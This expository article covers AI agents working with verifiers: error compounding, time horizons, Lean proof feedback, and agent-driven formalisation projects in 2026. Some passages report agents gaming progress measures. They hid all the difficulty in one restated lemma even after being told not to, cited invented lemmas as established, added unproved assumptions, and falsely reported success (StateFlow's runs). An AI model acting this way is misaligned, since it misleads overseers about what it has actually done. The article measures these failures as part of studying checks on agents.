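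Sah and colleagues report that agents' recovery rates after a blocked action ranged from almost zero to 21%. These low rates are weak evidence of a failure to use feedback, because the models struggled even without setbacks. They succeeded in only 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or tool errors, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections alone and 7.7% of those with both. The judge was also a prompted model of modest size, so these figures are a poor guide to how much running a compiler would reduce success. In the 28 episodes where the judge rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, which suggests that further retries would not have helped.

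### Retries and steps that are not independent

The figure of 111 attempts assumes that each retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But an agent that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason. METR runs each of its test tasks several times, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A model with independent runs predicts about 60%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A perfect check with unlimited retries could therefore raise its success rate on these tasks to about two-thirds, but probably not much further.

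Even rare impossible steps matter in a long chain. If one step in a thousand is impossible for an agent, a chain of 100 steps has a 90% chance of containing no such step, but a chain of 1,000 has only a 37% chance. The best remedy is to take a different route, such as proving the same theorem through another lemma, but a fixed sequence of steps doesn't allow this.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that early mistakes in long sequences can also raise the error rate on later steps. When an agent could still repair the damage, this makes the repair less likely to work. It doesn't change pⁿ, the probability that all n steps succeed, because a chain with one error already counts as a failure.

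Steps can also become harder because the task is longer. Zhao gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to those of a 24-step chain. Over 800 runs at each length, the model got those 24 steps right 697 times in the short chain and 573 times in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Measuring p on short tasks and raising it to a high power can therefore overestimate the success rate on long ones.

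Even so, pⁿ describes the general shape of the decline fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models and compared several curves for how success falls as the number of steps grows. A constant proportional loss per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain number of steps and then dropped sharply.

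### A million moves decided by vote

If long tasks make each step harder, one response is to give each step to a separate agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. By the formula pⁿ, a single agent would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. The system, called MAKER, gave each agent only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks, and had it choose one move. MAKER completed the puzzle with no errors.

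MAKER relied on voting between agents, without an outside check. To see how voting can achieve such accuracy, suppose agents vote until one move is d votes ahead. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

If each sampled answer is right with probability 0.99 and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

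Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If each attempt has a 0.05 chance of being right and the wrong votes agree, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With a sound check, the agent would still find the right answer, after 20 attempts on average. Voting can also fail badly when the votes aren't reasonably independent, as the olympiad judges' shared mistakes show. The puzzle suited voting unusually well because the agents already had a correct strategy, whereas in most long tasks an agent has to work out the steps itself.

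### Half-lives and time horizons

For ordinary tasks nobody can count the steps in advance, so researchers often use the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that the task contains. This rate of failure is called the hazard. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

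S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is pⁿ in continuous form, and h acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

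Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, the two curves give very different predictions away from the middle:

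| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% horizon | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The 99% horizon matters most when an agent is left unsupervised, but it is also the least certain. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the logistic curve's 99% horizon is 20 times longer.

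These curves don't even show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Suppose an agent gets through each hour with probability 0.9 on half of all tasks and 0.5 on the other half. Its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The chance of getting through an extra hour appears to rise from 70% to 76% and then 81%, although it is constant within each task, because the hard tasks account for fewer and fewer of the successes. Zhao proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted are compatible even with a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish a falling hazard from a changing mix of tasks, but only if the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and in Zhao's experiment it was harder.

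The horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure such models precisely, and METR later marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks, some far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

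The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

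Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap could come from requests that no agent could fulfil. If these make up more than a fifth of requests at every length, an agent never reaches 80%. But METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are also tidier than everyday work. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

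## How a verifier's output guides the next action

The more a check reveals about an error, the more of its work an agent can usually keep when it tries again.

### What a verdict can contain

Checks on a sorting function can return at least five kinds of output:

| Output | Example | Use to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | It has to try something else |
| Score | 61 of 100 lists sorted correctly | It can tell whether a revision is an improvement |
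| Located error | Unknown variable on line 4 | It knows where to look |
| Counterexample | [0, 0] gives [0] | It can trace one input through the code |
| Remaining goal | Still to prove: no element equal to the pivot is lost | It can work on that part alone |

The last kind comes mainly from proof assistants. After each tactic, Lean updates its list of open goals, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

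*OProver* (2026) measured the value of Lean's error messages with a model trained to revise failed proofs. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, the model solved 11.3% within 32 attempts when it could use the errors to revise each attempt, and 7.0% without revision. Part of the gap arises because an attempt with feedback could include many rounds, but revision also did better when the total number of generated proofs was the same. On four of five benchmarks, 16 rounds per attempt, the most tested, gave the best results for medium and large budgets. On PutnamBench, the hardest, eight rounds were better, because an attempt that starts badly may never recover and starting again is more likely to succeed.

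Much stronger systems now use the same cycle. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, has proved 670 of the 672 problems. It spends 86% of its running time generating text and 9% checking, so frequent checks add little time.

How the agent receives the feedback also matters. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, compared two simple proving loops that used the same model and a budget of $20 per problem. One loop, AxProverBase, had the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. The other, h1, let it make small edits and returned errors and open goals after each one. On 100 Putnam problems, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69. Some of the difference came from invalid library imports, which stopped 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations and which h1's setup rules out.

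### A failed proof and its repair

A problem from the 1986 Putnam competition asks for the largest value of f(x) = x³ − 3x among real numbers x with x⁴ + 36 ≤ 13x². The condition rearranges to (x² − 4)(x² − 9) ≤ 0, so x² lies between 4 and 9, and x lies between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2. The largest value is f(3) = 18. A Lean proof must show that f(x) is at most 18 for every permitted x and equals 18 for at least one of them.

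An abridged record in *OProver* shows a model working on the first part:

1. The goal was f(x) ≤ 18 for every permitted x.
2. The model proved x ≤ 3, wrote down x³ − 3x ≤ 18 as an intermediate step, and called `linarith`, a tactic that derives conclusions from linear inequalities.
3. Lean returned `linarith failed to find a contradiction`. (The tactic works by assuming the opposite of the goal.) Lean also listed the facts available at that point: x⁴ + 36 ≤ 13x², x ≤ 3 and x³ − 3x ≤ 18.
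4. In the next round, the model first proved 4 ≤ x² ≤ 9. It then split the proof into the cases x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2, and used a related tactic that can handle products to finish each case.

The error showed where the proof stopped but not what was missing. *OProver* attributes the failure to bounds that the model left implicit. But the listed facts already included x³ − 3x ≤ 18, the inequality the model needed, so the obstacle may have been how f was written in the goal. Either way, the more explicit proof got past this step.

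The revised file still wasn't a complete proof because it ended with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of a proof. The model had yet to show that a permitted x reaches 18. The value x = 3 does, and it is permitted because 81 + 36 = 13 × 9.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A counterexample is useful beyond the attempt that it refutes, because every later attempt must handle it too. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis builds an algorithm on this. The aim is to find a program f for which P(x, f(x)) holds for every input x, and the algorithm keeps a list of test inputs, E:

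1. Propose a program that is correct on every input in E.
2. Search for any input on which the program is wrong.
3. If there is none, return the program.
4. Otherwise, add the input to E and go back to step 1.

Suppose the task is to write a rule for leap years in the Gregorian calendar, and E contains 1995 and 1996. The first proposal is that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The checker goes through the years 1601 to 2000 and stops at 1700, which was not a leap year. The second proposal excludes years divisible by 100. It handles 1700 correctly but fails on 2000. The third proposal adds back years divisible by 400, and the checker finds no errors. Since the calendar repeats every 400 years, the rule is correct for all years. The agent never had to look at most of the 400 cases.

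Each counterexample eliminates at least the program that failed on it, so the loop must end if there are finitely many possible programs, though it could take a long time. A language model's fix for a new counterexample may make the program fail on an old one, so the agent should test each new program on the inputs in E before starting a new search. If the search in step 2 misses a counterexample, the loop can return an incorrect program.

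*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses counterexamples to help a language model write heuristics, functions that guide a planning program towards its goal. Many systems that write programs with language models run each candidate on a whole set of tasks and return a score. The paper's system stops at the first violation of a required property and gives the model the case that caused it, which saves computation and makes the feedback more specific. But it checks the property only on training tasks, so a pass doesn't establish that the property holds on other tasks. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), counterexamples also substantially improved models' ability to work out text-matching patterns from examples, especially when the checker clustered them.

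### Dividing long work into checked parts

An agent can use `sorry` to plan a long proof. It states the lemmas it expects to need, leaves a `sorry` in place of each proof, and writes the main argument. Lean can then confirm that the lemmas would imply the theorem before the agent tries to prove them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that removes each `sorry` just before compiling, so that Lean reports the exact goal at every gap.

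Other proofs depend only on a lemma's statement, not its proof. One agent can therefore prove a lemma while another uses it, and either can rewrite its own proof without affecting the other's. But if an agent changes the statement, for example by adding a condition, every proof that uses the lemma may fail. Lean then has to check them all again, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing a function.

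*LeanMarathon* (2026) used this structure to translate seven theorems from two research papers into Lean. It represented the work as a network of 302 statements to prove, and the result had to pass seven automatic checks. The finished proofs came to about 27,000 lines and contained no `sorry`. Larger formalisation projects also let many agents build on results that Lean has already accepted.

The files also serve as memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and its work tends to get worse as the context fills up. h1 therefore stops the model at intervals, has it summarise what it has learned, and starts a new context with the summary and the current proof file. Moalla and colleagues found that the model solved 50 of 100 Putnam problems when it did this after every turn, 72 after every ten turns and 60 after every 200. Useful detail is lost when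 the model summarises very often, but the context becomes long and cluttered if it rarely does so.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, published in May 2026, combines many of these methods. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version, a full version and two in between. All four start from a Lean file that has `sorry` in place of a theorem's proof and markers around the parts the agent may change.

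The basic agent runs the following loop with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro:

1. The model edits the file, Lean compiles it and returns any errors, and the model edits it again.
2. When the session ends, a separate program called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the model has added no forbidden axioms. If this check fails, the agent returns to the previous version of the file.
3. If gaps remain, the model records what it learned as a comment in the file, and a new session continues from there.

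Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

The full agent adds two components. The first is AlphaProof, an earlier system that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean. It tries to fill each gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof saves work because it shows that the lemma is false and the plan has to change. The agent stores proofs and disproofs so that other copies of the agent that reach the same goal can reuse them.

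The second component is an evolutionary search, in which ten copies share a database of unfinished proofs and start new attempts from the promising ones. This requires a ranking, but Lean gives no score for an unfinished proof. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares up to seven proofs at a time, and the system converts the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It then chooses a starting point from the 64 best-rated proofs using

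score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

where q is the proof's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the search has started from this proof, and V is the total for all the proofs under consideration. When V is 400, an unused proof gets a bonus of 4 and one used 39 times gets 0.1, so new ideas get a turn even if their ratings are low. The ratings only guide the search, since the final proof still has to pass Lean and SafeVerify.

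One example is a run on Erdős problem 125, which concerns two sets of whole numbers, those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those written that way in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. The agent guessed that they do not and divided the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but not the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The model then introduced two smaller lemmas, one about powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4 and another about the gaps between sums near such powers. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every remaining goal.

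The team ran the full agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting spending on the other 344. The team then tried simpler versions of the agent on those nine, and the basic agent solved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others.

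The team chose the nine problems from the full agent's successes, so the comparison can't show which version would solve more new problems. The basic agent's results depended heavily on the model, and it solved none of the nine with two smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 on some of the same problems, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five that all three systems solved at least once, the results were:

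| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full agent | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

A simple loop with good tools for searching the library and reading Lean's output did better than the more elaborate design. The exception was Problem 125, where all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time.

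### When feedback misleads

The number of gaps left in a proof can be a poor measure of progress. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated unfinished proofs, they found that the agent had often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Such a file has only one gap but is no closer to a proof. The agent kept doing this even after the team told it not to. Other unfinished proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as established results.

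An error can also appear far from its cause. Suppose a proof needs a < b, but the agent uses a theorem that gives only a ≤ b. Lean accepts that line, since it is true, and reports an error 20 lines later, where the proof needs the strict inequality. An agent that edits only the reported line may never fix the problem.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, created 260,000 faulty proofs by altering correct ones, and tested models on a sample of them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model built for Lean, repaired 34.2% of proofs in which a similar tactic had replaced the right one, but only 23.0% of those in which a similar theorem had replaced the right one. Each model had one try, so these figures understate what an agent could do over several rounds. Models can also learn to read the compiler's errors better. Training on the altered proofs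 raised the success rate of a smaller version of Goedel-Prover from 15.5% to 34.6%.

One mistake can produce many error messages. A missing bracket may make Lean misread everything after it, so most messages concern correct code. The repair instructions in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) therefore tell the model to fix early syntax errors first. They also warn that Lean's line numbers refer to the complete file, not the excerpt the model sees.

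Even accurate feedback tends to direct an agent's attention to details. *MathAdv* (2026) gave models up to three rounds of Lean error messages and found that these helped most with syntax and similar local mistakes. Once the models had fixed those, they often got stuck on goals that their approach could not prove, and Lean's error messages don't show that a whole strategy is wrong.

### Goal-Autopilot and claims of completion

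A verifier's feedback has no effect if the agent stops without requesting it. In one experiment by Moalla and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code solved 63 of 100 hard algebra problems with its usual tools and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools. The same model solved 83 in h1, where a rejected proof automatically starts another round and the model can't choose to stop.

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) applies a similar restriction to claims of success. A model first turns the user's goal into a sequence of stages, each with a gate, a command that tests whether the stage is complete. A scheduler then starts a new session for each step. The session reads the saved plan and progress, does the step, runs the gate and saves the result. The system can report "done" only after every gate has run and passed. If it can't pass them all, it stalls and reports that it has stalled.

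Deng proves that a report of "done" is always true under three assumptions. The gates must be sound, the system must have no way around them, and the conditions they test, g₁ to gₙ, must together imply the goal G:

g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G

The proof is short, but the third assumption is difficult because a model writes the plan. In an early trial, a weak model was asked for a safe calculator that would evaluate arithmetic expressions and reject attacks. It planned a function that added two whole numbers, and the system built it, passed every gate and reported success. Deng therefore added an audit of the plan before work begins. A short script checks for missing file names, tests and safety requirements, and a language model then reviews the plans that pass.

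The main test used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. Three models attempted each task five times, with a limit of ten minutes. The comparison system, StateFlow, also divides work into stages but can report success without passing a gate.

| Result on SWE-bench Lite | StateFlow | Goal-Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 750 | 750 |
| False reports of success | 253 (33.7%) | 5 (0.67%) |

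Goal-Autopilot solved none of these tasks. It falsely reported success in five runs and stalled in the other 745. A system that refused every task would have had an even lower rate of false reports. On 20 small programming tasks designed to catch careless solutions, Goal-Autopilot succeeded in about 27% of runs, but its rate of false reports was not clearly different from StateFlow's.

The gates probably contributed little to this result. Across both sets of tasks, 93.3% of Goal-Autopilot's stalls occurred because the audit rejected the plan before the agent started work. Some of those plans may have been good enough, since in a smaller trial the audit blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced a correct program.

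Deng argues that when an agent works unattended, stalling is better than falsely reporting success, because someone can pick up a stalled task, while a faulty patch may reach users before anyone reviews it. That is a good reason to require a passing check, but a person would still have had to do all 50 of the SWE-bench tasks.

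## Mathematics checked by proof assistants

In 1908 a prize of 100,000 German marks was on offer for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People produced 621 wrong proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic, and it took a careful reader to find the mistake in each. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to close.

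A proof assistant replaces this reading with a check by its kernel, which covers every step, including those a tired referee would skip. Checking a proof takes little time compared with searching for one. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof, found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland at MIT had compiled all of it shortly before noon the same day, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

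Failure also does less harm in mathematics than in most fields. A lemma that Lean has accepted stays proved even if the plan it was meant for fails, and a failed proof uses computing time but does no damage outside the computer. Agents can therefore keep trying after many failures, as they did in the largest projects of 2026.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to formalise Wiles's theorem, which means writing a proof in a form that a computer can check. The argument was already known, but formalising it required much more than transcribing it, because a published proof skips obvious steps and cites decades of earlier results. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contained only a fraction of those results.

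The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Their leftovers still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University under Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic and started the project. Prove2Me stores each theorem on a "card" and records which cards depend on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, in which work on a card usually went as follows:

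1. An agent writes a statement that the larger proof needs and posts it as a card.
2. Other agents check whether the statement is true as written.
3. An agent proves it, relying on the statements of other cards where necessary.
4. Lean checks the proof. Once every card beneath a theorem has a proof too, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The second step prevented a lot of wasted effort, because a failed proof attempt in Lean doesn't show that the lemma is false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a certain case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof.

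Saved results were sometimes unexpectedly useful. The agents had estimated that one part of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem would take weeks. An agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part.

The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also occasionally encouraged the agents or suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. But the agents built on human work, following a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from earlier formalisation projects.

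Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of August 17, the eleventh day. But it had checked the cards one at a time, so it could have missed a circular argument. If lemma A relies on lemma B and B relies on A, each proof can pass its own check without either lemma being established. A separate recheck therefore recompiled everything from source, compared each theorem with its card and confirmed that no dependencies were circular.

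The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic says an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 generated roughly six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce it, or about 200,000 per theorem. Checking a proof this large also takes powerful hardware. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code. It finally compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

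### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and any one reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat like primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that each finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

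The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though some put it closer to 10,000 pages (Scientific American, 2015). Its history gave good reason to want a mechanical check. The group theorist Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was finished, but one part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in another 1,221 pages.

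In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalised the theorem in 24 days, as Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, describes the division of labour in more detail. Axiom began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of agents claimed tasks through GitHub. Some agents broke theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged the code. An agent that needed a missing theorem could pass it on as a new task.

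*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. People did far more in this project than in the Fermat run. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the agents coordinated.

The agents themselves caused some of the obstacles. Early on, they often finished a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions did follow from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these assumptions.

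On October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the project completed only one of its tasks. The remaining tasks were so large that new lemmas were a poor guide to how much work was left. Axiom divided these tasks into smaller ones and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result the project needed.

The result has about 43.1 million lines of Lean, of which some 1.2 million came from a project at Tsinghua University. The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the literature as significant.

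One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's 2004 repair. A lemma equates two quantities, but an agent found a group in which one of them is 1 when the equation requires 2. Changing the equation to an inequality made the lemma true, but later steps had relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

The most serious error was in a 1986 paper by John Walter on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to identify a group from part of its internal structure. Walter assumed that a certain construction, applied to any group in one family, always produces another group in that family. An agent found that applying it to PSL₂(49) produces PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

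To find another route, Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The key idea came from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976, and the agents proved a new theorem in group theory to make it work. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route in the older literature that does not need the new theorem. The agents found the counterexample and proved the replacement, but the repair also depended on experts' knowledge of the field.

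### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Fermat and classification projects each pursued a single known theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released the results of a much broader search, in which an unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that it was given only a single prompt for most of them. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results took, on average, as much computing effort as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

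A success rate of 9% is good enough if someone can identify the successes, but Lean could identify them in only part of the release. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, by Xena's count, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking keeps such mistakes out. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake was likely to occur among them even if formal checking made no difference.

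Formalising a new proof need not take longer than finding it. OpenAI's agents also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents took roughly 88 hours to find the solution, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. But the effort of formalising a proof depends heavily on what the library already contains, as the unit distance proof showed.

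*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of Google DeepMind agents proved the case using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the number theorist Carlo Pagano. The conjecture predicts how often each possible class group occurs. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

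A computer checked the main theorems, so readers can rely on them regardless of who had the ideas. The check covers only the proofs, so it can't show how much credit belongs to Pagano and how much to the agents.

### Compared with human formalisation

Before AI agents, formalising a major theorem took a team years. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for three such projects and for its own Tsinghua project, which Axiom later built on. The last two rows add the projects by Anthropic and Axiom.

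| Project | Who did the work | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd Order Theorem | People | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | People | 11 years (about 20 work-years) | 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | People | 18 months | 90,000 |
| Parts of the classification (FormaTheoria) | People with AI agents | 7 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI agents, with one researcher setting priorities | 11 days | 13 million |
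| Whole classification | AI agents, with a team of people | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The Odd Order Theorem, which states that every group with an odd number of elements breaks down into the simplest kind of building block, allows the closest comparison with human work. People took six years to formalise it in Rocq, while FormaTheoria formalised it and several other theorems in Lean in about seven months. Fermat's Last Theorem allows another comparison, as Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

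Calendar time exaggerates the gap, because the agents worked in parallel, day and night. If 50 agents worked continuously for 11 days, they put in 13,200 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Nie and colleagues found that planning parallel work around the dependencies between lemmas cut proof construction time by 76% on the targets they tested.

More lines of code do not mean that the agents did more mathematics, either. Human formalisers try to write short proofs that others can reuse, whereas most of the Fermat proof is machine-written code in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would not yet accept. The later projects also started with far better libraries than the earlier ones.

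The clearer change is that the agents need less help. In September 2025, people supervising an agent called Gauss rewrote its plan whenever it struggled, according to a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). They supplied better statements and proofs in ordinary mathematical language for the agent to translate. Eleven months later, the Fermat agents wrote the plans, statements and proofs themselves.

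### What a checked proof leaves undone

Lean would accept a correct proof of either 7 × 13 = 91 or Fermat's Last Theorem, but it does not measure which is more important, so the choice of which theorems are worth proving has to come from outside Lean. In these projects, the mathematicians who posed the problems and the companies that selected them had largely made that choice before the agents began.

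A checked proof may also explain very little. Alpöge's write-up of the Riemann proof is four pages long, while attempts to have Claude produce a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. On the day the proof was released, nobody yet understood its many steps. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which this proof leaves unanswered.

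A 940-page proposed proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, appeared the same day. The number theorist Brian Conrad had already been studying it for months. Experts could follow Masullo's reasoning but could not yet confirm that it was correct. They were soon able to confirm Claude's proof, even though they could not follow it.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is close to an appeal to authority. Mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why two is the maximum. A mathematician who relies on a certificate instead learns that the theorem is true but misses the intuition that would help with the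 next problem.

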